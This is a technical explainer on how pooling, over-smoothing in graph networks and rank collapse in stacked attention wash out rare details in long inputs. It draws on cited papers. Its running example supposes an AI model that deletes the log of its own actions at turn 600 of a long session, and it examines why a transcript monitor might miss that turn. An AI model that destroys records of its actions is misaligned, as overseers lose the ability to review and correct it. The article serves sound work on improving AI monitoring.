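# How pooling and repeated averaging lose local detail in long inputs

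## How a network combines many parts into one representation

Neural networks often have to produce one answer about an input that has many parts. A chemist might want one toxicity value for a molecule of forty atoms, and a company that runs an AI assistant might want one verdict, harmful or harmless, on a conversation that lasted days. The network represents each part as a list of numbers and usually combines the lists with a weighted average. An average works for any number of parts and smooths out noise in individual ones. The same smoothing loses detail, because one unusual value among a thousand ordinary ones hardly changes the mean. Researchers have described several forms of this loss, including over-smoothing in graph networks, rank collapse in stacked attention layers and the dilution of attention in long texts. These have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

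An AI assistant might help a programmer over 1,000 turns (a turn is one message) and, in turn 600, delete the log that records its own actions. Nothing is wrong in the other 999 turns. A monitor, which is any system that checks transcripts for a given kind of content or conduct, should flag the transcript of this conversation but not an otherwise identical one in which the assistant opens the log in turn 600 without changing it.

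### Tokens, layers and representations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 100 tokens a turn, the transcript is 100,000 tokens long, and turn 600 makes up 0.1% of it. The model holds a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, for each token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The base version used vectors of 512 numbers. A vector like this is a representation, which means the numbers a network uses to encode part or all of its input.

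The network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in one vector per token and returns a new vector for each. The word "log" enters the first layer with the same vector in every sentence. After a few layers, its vector also carries some information from the surrounding words, so the log in turn 600 has a different vector from a log in a fireplace. According to *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a model has several dozen layers, the vector at each position can draw on the positions before it, and the answer comes from the vector at the last position after the final layer. Anything turn 600 contributes to a verdict must therefore pass from its own 100 positions to the end of the input, through layers that mix it with information from the rest of the input.

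### Averaging between neighbours in a graph

The mixing is easiest to follow in a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges, such as atoms connected by bonds or papers connected by citations. A graph neural network gives every node a vector and updates the vectors in rounds, one per layer. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) breaks each round into three steps. The network computes a message from each neighbour of a node, combines the messages into a single vector, and uses that vector and the node's old one to update the node. The combining step, called aggregation, can be a sum, a mean, a maximum or any other function whose result doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours.

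Keriven (2022), in *Not too little, not too much*, analyses the version with the mean. One round computes

$$x_i' = \sum_j L_{ij}\, \Psi(x_j), \qquad L_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_m a_{im}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of node $j$ before the round, $x_i'$ is the vector of node $i$ after it, $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ (zero if they share no edge), and $\Psi$ is a function the network learns. Dividing by the total strength makes each node's weights $L_{ij}$ sum to one.

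Suppose $\Psi$ changes nothing, and treat the transcript as a graph in which every turn has an edge to itself, to the turn before and to the turn after. Turn 600 starts with the value 1 and all other turns start with 0. After one round of averaging, turns 599, 600 and 601 each hold 1/3. After a second round, the values from turn 598 to turn 602 are 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The total is still 1, but it is now spread across five turns, four of which started at 0. If the weights form a matrix $L$ whose rows each sum to one, $k$ rounds multiply the starting vectors by $L^k$. Over-smoothing is the effect of this repeated averaging as $k$ grows.

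### Attention as averaging over a graph

Text comes without edges, so a transformer computes them. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key gives a score, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

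$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'})}, \qquad \tilde{h}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues also divide each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, to keep the scores moderate. Softmax then turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are positive and sum to one, so attention is a weighted average. Softmax can make a weight tiny but never exactly zero, as Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*. Each added token therefore reduces the weight on the others, which is how attention dilution begins.

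The attention weights form a matrix with a row for each token, which has the same form as $L$. Joshi shows that the update equations are those of a graph network on a complete graph, where every token is a neighbour of every other and the attention weight is the strength of the edge. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) likewise treat the attention matrix as a probabilistic directed graph in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. But in plain mean aggregation the graph fixes the weights, whereas attention computes new weights from the content in every layer, and training can produce a layer that puts nearly all its weight on one token. Results about repeated averaging on fixed graphs therefore apply to language models only to the extent that trained attention spreads its weight across tokens.

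"Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) acknowledges a "reduced effective resolution due to averaging attention-weighted positions" and uses multi-head attention to counteract it. The model runs several attention computations in parallel (eight in the original model), each with its own matrices. One head can then average broadly over the conversation while another gives most of its weight to file names.

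Four other components of a transformer affect how much of turn 600 survives.

- A residual connection adds a token's old vector to the output of the attention step, so that what the token carried before the mixing is still in the sum.
- The feed-forward layer passes each token's vector through a small network of its own. It moves nothing between tokens, but it can enlarge a small difference within one.
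- Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size, which stops the sums from growing layer by layer.
- In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, and softmax turns these into weights of exactly zero. Turn 600 can then draw on nothing that follows it, and only the last position can draw on the whole transcript.

### The final pooling step

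After the last layer there are 100,000 vectors, but the monitor must produce one verdict. Pooling combines a set of vectors or scores into one. A designer can take the mean, keep the largest value, or let the network learn a set of weights. A designer can also use only the vector at the last position and rely on attention to have gathered the relevant information there. Language models do this when they predict the next token. Barbero and colleagues note that this prediction usually depends on the last vector alone.

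Pooling can lose turn 600 even when every earlier layer has worked perfectly. Suppose the monitor scores each turn between 0 and 1, giving 0.99 to turn 600 and 0.01 to every other turn. The transcript's mean score is 0.011 and its harmless twin's is 0.010, too close for any sensible threshold to separate. The maximum scores, 0.99 and 0.01, are easy to separate, but if the monitor mistakenly gives a single ordinary turn in the twin a score of 0.95, the maximum raises a false alarm.

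### What averaging is good for

Some averaging is necessary. If the programmer had asked for the deletion in turn 598, turn 600 would be harmless, and only a representation that has taken in turn 598 can register the difference. That is the benefit of context. The other benefit is that averages remove noise, and a calculation in *Spectral Graph Pruning Against Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2024) puts numbers on it. Nodes belong to one of two classes, and each carries a single noisy measurement with a mean of +1 in one class, −1 in the other, and a variance of 1. Take a node of the first class with $p$ neighbours from its own class and $q$ from the other. After one round of averaging, its value has

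$$\text{mean } \frac{1+p-q}{1+p+q}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{1}{1+p+q}$$

When a turn has two neighbours of its own class and none of the other, averaging keeps the mean at 1 and reduces the variance to a third. Adding two neighbours of the other class reduces the variance further, to 0.2, but also reduces the mean to 0.2. The remaining noise, a standard deviation of about 0.45, is then more than twice the signal. The result is worse for turn 600, which has two neighbours of the other class and none of its own, so its expected value after one round is −1/3, which has the wrong sign.

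Keriven proved that in simplified linear networks on random graphs, some finite number of averaging rounds gives better predictions than either none or infinitely many. In classification, this happens because averaging pulls nodes within a community together faster than it pulls the communities together. In Cora and Citeseer, two citation networks, papers with the same label have formed groups after 10 rounds, but the groups have collapsed to a point after 500. According to the review in *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026), the 2018 paper that coined the term over-smoothing also argued that smoothing is a key reason why graph convolution works. Whether averaging helps therefore depends on how much is done and on whether the node resembles its neighbours, which a lone important turn does not.

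### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The complaint that a network "loses detail" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

In both over-smoothing and rank collapse, the parts of one input become alike. One can test for this by comparing the vectors of two turns in the same transcript, such as turns 599 and 600.

Whether different inputs become alike is a separate question from whether the parts of one input do. To test it, one compares the final vector of the transcript with that of its harmless twin. In Keriven's limit of infinitely many rounds, every node in an input has the same vector, but that vector is a weighted average of the starting vectors, so two inputs with different starting vectors will generally end with different vectors. Conversely, two inputs can each have a thousand distinct turn vectors and still have almost the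 same mean.

Barbero and colleagues proved a result about the last token, which they call representational collapse. They compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. If the positional information (the signal attention uses to locate tokens) fades with distance, the final representations of the two come arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. In a related test, they asked Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, for the last element of a long row of ones ending in a zero. At around 300 elements, it began to answer "one". The theorem covers only a repeated last token, a narrower case than a changed turn in the middle of a transcript.

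Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They proved that, for practically all parameter settings, different prompts give different last-token representations, and they found no identical pair in billions of comparisons across six language models. Both results can hold, because two representations can differ and still be very close. Rounding can then erase the difference. Suppose one number in the turn vectors is 1 for every ordinary turn and 2 for turn 600. The mean over the transcript is 1.001 and the mean over the twin is 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so the computer rounds 1.001 to 1 and the two means become identical. Nikolaou and colleagues name quantisation, the deliberate rounding of a model's numbers, as an exception to their result.

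A wrong answer doesn't prove that the representation has lost the detail, because the readout, the step that turns a representation into an answer, may fail to use it. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 pairs of random keys and values and asked for the value that went with one key. A probe on the last token's vector at the best layer could locate the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model's own answer was wrong. They acknowledge that encoding a location is different from being able to reproduce the value there. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) traced a smaller failure, a counting error, to one part of the network. Llama-3.2-1B, asked how often "apple"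 occurs in a list of ten, answers 8. Probes recover the right count at every layer after the embedding, and one late feed-forward block produces the 8. However, each extra "apple" also lengthens the prompt by a token, so a good probe score alone doesn't show whether the activations encode the count or just the prompt's length.

If the final vector no longer contains information from turn 600, no readout can recover it, so the monitor's designer has to change the layers, the pooling or the length of the input. If the information is still there, a better readout may be enough. Laubrock found that probes could separate human from machine-written German texts well, while the models' own answers often ranked them in the wrong order. Adding 2,000 labelled newspaper examples to the training data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but barely changed what probes found at the text's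 positions. The same examples inverted the answers on chat messages, so a repaired readout can fail on a new kind of text.

Long inputs may do some of their harm without any averaging over irrelevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, placed up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts of an exam problem and the question. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and the question word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. They saw a similar drop when they masked the irrelevant tokens, which gives those tokens an attention weight of zero, so that only the distance between the facts and the question changed.

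## Repeated averaging over graphs

Three nodes are enough to show over-smoothing. Join them in a row, call their values $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let each node take the mean of itself and its neighbours:

$$a' = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad b' = \frac{a+b+c}{3}, \qquad c' = \frac{b+c}{2}$$

Subtracting $c'$ from $a'$ removes $b$ and leaves $(a-c)/2$, so the difference between the two end nodes halves at every layer, whatever the middle node holds. If $a$ starts at 1 and the others at 0, the difference is 1/2 after one layer, 1/4 after two and 1/1024 after ten, when the three nodes hold 0.2862, 0.2857 and 0.2852.

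With more layers, all three values approach $(2a+3b+2c)/7$, where the weights 2, 3 and 2 are the number of values each node averages. A 1 at either end, with 0s elsewhere, approaches 2/7 at every node, so the limit doesn't show which end it started from. A 1 in the middle approaches 3/7. The limit still depends on how many connections the starting node has, but not on its position.

### The second eigenvalue sets the speed

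An eigenvector of the averaging matrix $L$ is a pattern of node values that a layer rescales without changing its shape, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The path has three such patterns. Any starting values $x$ are a sum of them, so $k$ layers give

$$L^k x = c_1 (1,1,1) + c_2 \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k (1,0,-1) + c_3 \left(-\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^k (3,-4,3)$$

Repeated averaging leaves only the flat pattern, where every node has the same value, in any connected graph whose nodes include themselves in the average. The flat pattern has eigenvalue 1, and all other eigenvalues are smaller in absolute value. The largest of those, $\lambda$, determines how quickly the last differences disappear.

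That pace varies enormously. If every node is a neighbour of every other and all weights are equal, $\lambda$ is 0 and a single layer makes the nodes identical. In the chain of 1,000 turns from the previous section, $\lambda$ is about 0.999997, and the slowest pattern, a gradual drift from the first turn to the last, takes some 210,000 layers to halve. Local detail disappears long before the graph as a whole becomes uniform, because sharp local patterns have eigenvalues well below $\lambda$. The value at turn 600 falls from 1 to 0.15 in ten layers. In the limit every turn would hold about 0.001, practically the plain mean over the transcript.

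### Graph convolutional networks

Most of the research on over-smoothing concerns the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling introduced in 2017. One layer computes

$$X^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}\, X^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\big)$$

The rows of $X$ are the node vectors. The matrix $\hat{A}$ averages them over neighbours, with a weight of $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$ between neighbouring nodes $i$ and $j$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of neighbours they have. $W$ is a learned weight matrix that acts on each node separately, and $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

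Li, Han and Wu showed in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) that multiplying by $\hat{A}$ is a form of Laplacian smoothing, an older technique that moves each value towards the average of its neighbours. The first rounds of smoothing improve accuracy considerably. On the citation network Cora, with 20 labelled papers per class, networks without the averaging step classified 53% of papers correctly with one layer and 56% with two, while GCNs reached 71% and 80%.

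More layers can undo the gain. Li and colleagues ran untrained GCNs of one to five layers on a social network of 34 karate club members who form two groups. Two layers separated the groups fairly well, but from the third layer on the groups mixed. Li and colleagues also proved that if averaging with $\hat{A}$ is repeated indefinitely, node values within a connected graph become proportional to the square root of $d_i+1$, so nodes with equally many neighbours become identical. The proof covers only the averaging, not $W$ or ReLU. However, information in a two-layer GCN travels only two edges, so when few nodes are labelled, information from them never reaches most of the graph.

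### Measuring the loss

The usual measure of how much neighbouring nodes differ is the Dirichlet energy. Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra (2023), in *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, write it as

$$E(X) = \frac{1}{v} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert X_i - X_j \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the number of nodes and $N_i$ the set of neighbours of node $i$. For the path that starts at 1, 0 and 0, the energy is 0.67 at the start and about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ after ten layers.

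Their definition of over-smoothing allows any measure $\mu$ that is zero exactly when all nodes hold the same vector and that obeys $\mu(X+Y) \le \mu(X) + \mu(Y)$. The square root of the Dirichlet energy qualifies. A network over-smooths if the measure falls exponentially with the layer number $n$:

$$\mu(X^{n}) \le C_1 e^{-C_2 n}, \qquad C_1, C_2 > 0$$

In the path, $C_2$ is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Rusch and colleagues require exponential decline because slower declines do little harm at realistic depths. An energy that fell from 100 in proportion to $1/n$ would still be about 1 after 128 layers. The definition is only meaningful as a description of a trend, because in a network of fixed depth the inequality always holds if $C_1$ is large enough.

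They tested whether real designs behave this way by passing random node vectors through the GCN, the graph attention network (GAT) and GraphSAGE, three popular designs. They ran the tests on the small Texas graph, Cora and a large Facebook network. In all cases the energy fell exponentially and reached zero, to within the computer's precision, after at most 64 layers.

### Large weights can counteract the averaging

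A trained network also multiplies by $W$, which can enlarge the differences that averaging shrinks. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, worked out which effect wins. Let $d(X)$ be the distance from $X$ to the nearest state in which nodes of equal degree, within a connected part of the graph, hold identical vectors. They proved that

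$$d\big(X^{(l)}\big) \le (s\lambda)^l\, d\big(X^{(0)}\big)$$

Here $s$ is the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector (its largest singular value). Averaging multiplies the distance by at most $\lambda$, the weights multiply it by at most $s$, and ReLU never increases it. If $s\lambda < 1$, everything except each node's degree and the connected part it belongs to vanishes exponentially. If $s < 1$, the whole output shrinks to zero, so the nodes become alike trivially. The interesting cases are those with $s$ between 1 and $1/\lambda$, which is 2 for the three-node path.

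On sparse graphs, that range is very narrow. The threshold $1/\lambda$ is about 1.0036 for the citation networks Oono and Suzuki used, so they added random edges to Cora to raise it to 1.11. On this denser graph, GCNs with weights above the threshold performed better than those below it in almost every configuration. When they trained a three-layer GCN without constraining its weights, $s$ didn't shrink into the region where the theorem predicts collapse. They conclude that the theorem applies to very few GCNs on sparse graphs. On dense random graphs, the threshold grows without limit as the graph gets larger, so most GCNs fall below it when the graph is large.

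When the weights are above the threshold, the bound grows with depth, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee about whether a network keeps its nodes apart.

### Why learned attention weights do not remove the effect

A GAT uses attention, so it could in principle learn to preserve an unusual node's values. But attention is still a weighted average, so every new value lies between the smallest and largest of the old ones.

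Suppose no weight in the path falls below some small number $\varepsilon$. Both end nodes then put at least $\varepsilon$ on the middle node they share, so each layer leaves at most a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the gap between the largest and smallest value, even if the weights change from layer to layer. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 35% of the gap remains after ten layers. Attention can slow this process by pushing $\varepsilon$ towards zero, so that nodes nearly ignore their neighbours. Averaging can't widen the gap again, so any widening has to come from the weight matrices.

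*The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier proofs that a GAT's node vectors converge on one shared vector, while a GCN's converge on a shared vector scaled by node degree.

### Scale changes the diagnosis

Suppose each average in the three-node path is multiplied by a weight of 2. The difference between the end nodes then stays at 1, and the Dirichlet energy stops falling. But their common level doubles at each layer, so after ten layers they hold about 293.1 and 292.1. The difference is then only about 1 part in 293 of their values, and this fraction keeps halving with each layer.

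Roth (2024), in *Simplifying the Theory on Over-Smoothing*, shows that this is power iteration, a textbook method for finding a matrix's leading eigenvector by multiplying a vector by the matrix again and again. With the same weights in every layer and no ReLU, $k$ layers compute $A^k X W^k$, where $A$ is any averaging matrix. Split $X$ into eigenvector patterns. The part that belongs to eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $A$ and $\omega_j$ of $W$ grows as $(\lambda_i \omega_j)^k$. Comparing the second node pattern with the leading one, for the same $\omega_j$, gives

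$$\frac{(\lambda_2\, \omega_j)^k}{(\lambda_1\, \omega_j)^k} = \left(\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\right)^k$$

Because the weights cancel, the leading pattern comes to dominate however large they are, and every feature ends up as a multiple of that pattern over the nodes. Roth calls this rank collapse, a term also used for the analogous effect in transformers. He treats over-smoothing as the case where the leading pattern is constant across nodes or follows node degree. To detect rank collapse, he divides $X$ by its overall size before measuring.

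Roth then tested 14 untrained designs, with ReLU included, on the karate club graph, at depths of up to 96 layers and with 50 random initialisations each. The GCN, the GAT and a GCN with residual connections all collapsed. GCNs with PairNorm or batch normalisation, which recentre and rescale the vectors after each layer, did not. GCNII, which mixes the node's starting vector into every layer, did not collapse with its normal weights but did when he doubled them, presumably because the growing values outweighed the starting vector's constant contribution.

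Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, ran a similar comparison on Cora. The GCN's Dirichlet energy collapsed with ordinary weights and exploded with doubled weights. When they divided the energy by the squared size of the vectors, it stayed flat in both cases, so they inferred that the GCN was rescaling its vectors and not necessarily smoothing them.

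The inference is weaker than it looks, because a flat line on a measure that doesn't correct for degree is compatible with full collapse. Their scaled measure is zero only when all nodes hold the same vector, but a GCN's limit is proportional to the square root of $d_i+1$. On the three-node path, a completely collapsed GCN would still score about 0.03. Roth's results support this, since his GCN's energy fell to zero only under the version that corrects for degree.

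Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, found that the Dirichlet energy of GCNs they had tuned and trained did not fall exponentially, although the angles between nearby node vectors did shrink somewhat. They suggest that the vectors were growing longer while turning towards one another, as they do on the path with a weight of 2.

### Keeping nodes distinct does not make them useful

Rusch and colleagues conclude that preventing over-smoothing is necessary for a good deep network but not sufficient. They tested trained networks of 1 to 128 layers on Cora. Adding a bias, a constant vector, to each layer of a GCN was enough to keep its Dirichlet energy steady, but its accuracy fell about as badly as that of the plain GCN. PairNorm also held the energy constant, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond 32 layers. Only gradient gating, or G², which slows a node's updates as its neighbours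 become similar to it, kept both the energy and the accuracy up.

Some popular remedies don't even keep the nodes distinct. In the survey's experiments with random node vectors, the energy still fell exponentially in a GCN with residual connections and in another with DropEdge, which removes random edges during training.

The path shows how nodes can stay distinct without staying informative. Take the values after ten layers, subtract their mean and rescale what is left, roughly as PairNorm does. The result is a large, clear difference between the end nodes, in the pattern $(1, 0, -1)$. But nearly every starting point gives that same pattern, up to its sign. Normalisation has magnified the slowest surviving pattern, and the faster ones are still gone. (With ReLU and learned weights the outcome is less simple, as Roth's results for PairNorm show.)

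Kormann and colleagues provide the broadest test of accuracy. They tuned and trained a GCN and three remedies on seven node-classification datasets, at depths from 2 to 64 layers. The accuracies on three of the datasets, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Network | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 77.1 | 74.3 | 36.0 | 31.9 |
| Cora | GCN with PairNorm | 69.6 | 63.9 | 60.4 | 38.5 |
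| Cora | GCNII | 76.3 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| Cora | G² | 74.0 | 75.2 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
| PubMed | GCN | 87.7 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 40.5 |
| PubMed | GCN with PairNorm | 87.9 | 86.4 | 85.8 | 80.2 |
| PubMed | GCNII | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| PubMed | G² | 87.6 | 87.0 | 86.8 | 63.2 |
| Roman-Empire | GCN | 41.5 | 27.3 | 18.7 | 14.6 |
| Roman-Empire | GCN with PairNorm | 37.3 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| Roman-Empire | GCNII | 56.9 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 58.0 |
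| Roman-Empire | G² | 62.5 | 62.9 | 60.6 | out of memory |

The plain GCN did best with two layers on all seven datasets. GCNII mostly stayed accurate at any depth, but extra layers helped little. Its best result beat its two-layer result by at most 1.6 percentage points, except on Roman-Empire, where using four layers instead of two added 8.2 points.

### Why deep graph networks fail

Since 2025 several researchers have argued that the field has overrated over-smoothing. They offer different culprits, and the evidence supports them to different degrees.

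Park and colleagues attribute the growing similarity of node vectors to vanishing signals. They measured how quickly the vectors became alike in 128-layer GCNs and GATs with only some of the components in place, using Cora and a second graph, Chameleon. With averaging alone, the differences between vectors shrank slowly. With the weights and ReLU but no averaging, they shrank exponentially, about as fast as in the full network, because all values shrank toward zero within the first few layers. ReLU removes negative numbers, and a common way of setting the initial weights (Glorot initialisation) doesn't make up for the loss. Ordinary deep networks have the same problem, and their gradients, which are used to adjust each layer's weights, vanish with it.

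This fits Oono and Suzuki's figures. If $1/\lambda$ is 1.0036, averaging alone leaves 63% of the slowest pattern after 128 layers, so a much faster collapse on such a graph must have another cause. The same point also means that many published energy curves combine the effects of averaging and shrinking values, because an energy that isn't adjusted for scale falls to zero when the values do. But Park and colleagues go too far in calling the role of averaging marginal. Differences between a node and its immediate neighbours fade much sooner than the slowest pattern, and collapse still appears under Roth's measure, which removes the effect of scale.

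They also gave every node the same starting vector and found that a trained GCN could make the nodes distinct again. This is evidence against the idea that smooth representations make training impossible. However, the new differences come from the nodes' degrees, which the GCN's averaging weights reflect, and the original vectors can't be recovered from them. In the chain of turns, all turns except the two at the ends have the same number of neighbours, so degree would not help find turn 600.

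Vanishing gradients and over-smoothing are also partly linked. In the three-node path, ten layers multiply the difference between the end nodes by 1/1024. By the chain rule, the gradient of the final difference with respect to the initial one is also 1/1024. A network trained to distinguish the two ends therefore gets almost no gradient signal for doing so in its early layers. *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) claims more generally that graph networks suffer extreme gradient vanishing after only a few layers, and that over-smoothing is directly related to the mechanism behind it. Park and colleagues report training GCNs of up to 1,024 layers by combining residual connections with batch normalisation, but this combination treats both problems, so their result can't show which one was serious.

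Kormann and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy in deeper networks to the data. They argue that most tasks need information from only a few steps away, and that each further layer brings in nodes irrelevant to the label. On Roman-Empire and Photo, two of their datasets, the GCN's accuracy fell before its node vectors had become much more alike. On Cora at 8 layers and PubMed at 32 and 64, accuracy fell as the vectors became more alike, which they accept could indicate over-smoothing.

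Their results make a good case that these benchmarks don't reward depth, but are less convincing on why depth does so much damage. On Cora, a 64-layer GCNII draws on the same nodes as a 64-layer GCN but scores 76.3% to the GCN's 31.9%, so irrelevant nodes can't be the whole explanation. The GCN also scores exactly 31.9% at 16, 32 and 64 layers, which suggests that it assigns every paper the same label. On Roman-Empire, going from two layers to four lowered the GCN's score by 14 points and raised GCNII's by 8. The wider neighbourhood evidently held useful information, but the GCN lost more information through mixing than it gained. The most likely reason for the difference is that GCNII keeps adding back each node's own starting vector.

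Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica argue that a classifier needs nodes with different labels to remain separable, so similarity is the wrong thing to measure. In the useful phase of smoothing that Keriven described, the overall energy drops while classification becomes easier. Doubling all the weights raises the energy but leaves accuracy unchanged. They also note that many demonstrations of over-smoothing use untrained networks, and that no one has proved that collapse is inevitable under realistic training.

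On sparse citation graphs, very deep plain GCNs probably fail more because of vanishing signals than because of averaging, and the remedies fail to beat shallow networks mostly because the tasks don't need depth. Neither finding shows how much smoothing hurts performance on tasks that do need information from distant nodes. For such tasks, Kormann and colleagues would avoid the question by using other tools, such as graph transformers or added shortcut edges. They also observe that a network can have any depth without over-smoothing if only a few of its layers exchange information between nodes and the rest process each node separately.

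Their accuracy figures are also averages over all test nodes, so a node that differs from everything around it barely affects them. In the first section's calculation, turn 600 had an expected value with the wrong sign after one round of averaging. A two-layer GCN that does well on a benchmark could still make that mistake on every node that differs from its surroundings.

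## Stacked attention layers and the collapse of token differences

Averaging with fixed weights shrinks the difference between two nodes by roughly the same factor at every layer. Attention computes new weights in each layer from the token vectors, which can make differences vanish much faster. Once tokens are similar, they distribute their weights similarly, so the next layer makes them even more similar. Depth alone can cause this collapse, even in a short text.

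To measure it, write the token vectors of one input as a matrix $X$ with one row per token, and subtract from every row the vector that all tokens have in common. What remains is the residual,

$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $x$ is the vector that makes the remainder smallest (usually the mean of the rows). If two tokens hold the numbers 5 and 3, the common value is 4 and the residual is 1 and −1. When the residual is zero, all tokens hold the same vector and $X$ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Rank collapse is the shrinking of the residual, relative to the size of $X$, as the network gets deeper. It is the transformer's counterpart of over-smoothing. Despite the name, the residual has nothing to do with residual connections.

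### Why the differences shrink cubically

Suppose two tokens hold the numbers $r$ and $-r$, and each token's query, key and value all equal its number. The first token's score is $r^2$ with itself and $-r^2$ with the other. After softmax, the two weights differ by $\tanh(r^2)$, so the first token's new value is $r\tanh(r^2)$ and the second's is the negative of that. For small $r$, $\tanh(r^2)$ is about $r^2$, so the layer turns $r$ into roughly $r^3$. If $r$ starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.122 after one layer, 0.0018 after two and about 6 billionths after three. Fixed averaging that halved the difference between the tokens at each layer would leave $r$ at about 0.06 after three layers.

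Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that something similar holds for any number of tokens. They split each token vector into the common part and its residual before computing the scores. One part of each score is then the same for every token that could receive weight, and softmax ignores it. Another part is the same for every token that gives weight, so it can't make their weights differ. Only a product of two residuals is left to do that. The weights therefore differ by an amount of order $r^2$, and they multiply values that differ by an amount of order $r$. For layers with $H$ attention heads and nothing else, the size $r_l$ of the residual after layer $l$ obeys

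$$r_{l+1} \le c\, r_l^3, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

where $d_{qk}$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the combined size of each head's weight matrices. Applying this $L$ times gives the theorem:

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{L}) \rVert \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, \lVert \mathrm{res}(X) \rVert^{3^L}$$

With $c = 1$ and a starting residual of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and about 7 in a billion after three. Dong and colleagues call this decline doubly exponential because the number of zeros after the decimal point roughly triples with each layer, whereas an exponential decline would add a fixed number.

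### When the bound gives no information

The bound falls with depth only if $c\,r_0^2 < 1$, where $r_0$ is the starting residual. With $c = 1$ and $r_0 = 2$, the bound is 8 after one layer, 512 after two and 134 million after three, which is too loose to show that the residual shrinks at all. In the two-token example, the same starting residual shrinks only to 1.9987 after one layer, and halving the difference between the tokens would take more than 100 layers. This is because each token's score with itself is so much higher than its score with the other that it puts almost all its attention weight on itself. Sharp attention can therefore preserve differences through many layers without help from other components.

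Realistic inputs are far outside the range that the theorem covers. Dong and colleagues measure the size of a matrix as the geometric mean of its largest column sum and largest row sum, ignoring signs. If each of the 512 numbers in every token vector of the 100,000-token transcript differs from its counterpart in the common vector by about 1, the size of the residual is about 7,200. With the eight heads and 64-number queries of the original transformer, $c$ is $4\beta$, so the bound would fall only if $\beta$ were below 5 billionths.

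Tokens can become alike even when the bound is uninformative. Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic because they saw collapse well outside it. Repeated averaging still shrinks the differences between tokens there, but more slowly than the cubic rate.

### Residual connections and feed-forward layers

A residual connection adds each token's old vector to the mixed one. To study the effect over many layers, Dong and colleagues expand the network into paths. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the heads or, if there is a residual connection, bypasses the layer. With six layers and two heads, a network without residual connections has 64 paths, all of which go through six rounds of attention. With residual connections, it has 729 paths, including one that bypasses every layer and delivers the original tokens, and 12 that go through attention only once.

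The short paths also contribute most to a transformer's performance. Dong and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks and then made predictions using paths of only one length at a time. In a memorisation task, paths with one round of attention were more than 80% accurate, while long paths were barely better than guessing. They then removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019, and ran them on 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The differences between token representations collapsed rapidly in all three.

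Still, residual connections alone do not guarantee that differences between tokens survive. Dong and colleagues prove only that infinitely many choices of weights keep these differences from shrinking, and their example sets all value matrices to zero, so that attention contributes nothing. Other choices do cause collapse. In the two-token example with a starting difference of 2, a residual connection combined with a value weight of −1 leaves a difference of only 2 − 1.9987 = 0.0013 after one layer. With a value weight of +1, the difference nearly doubles.

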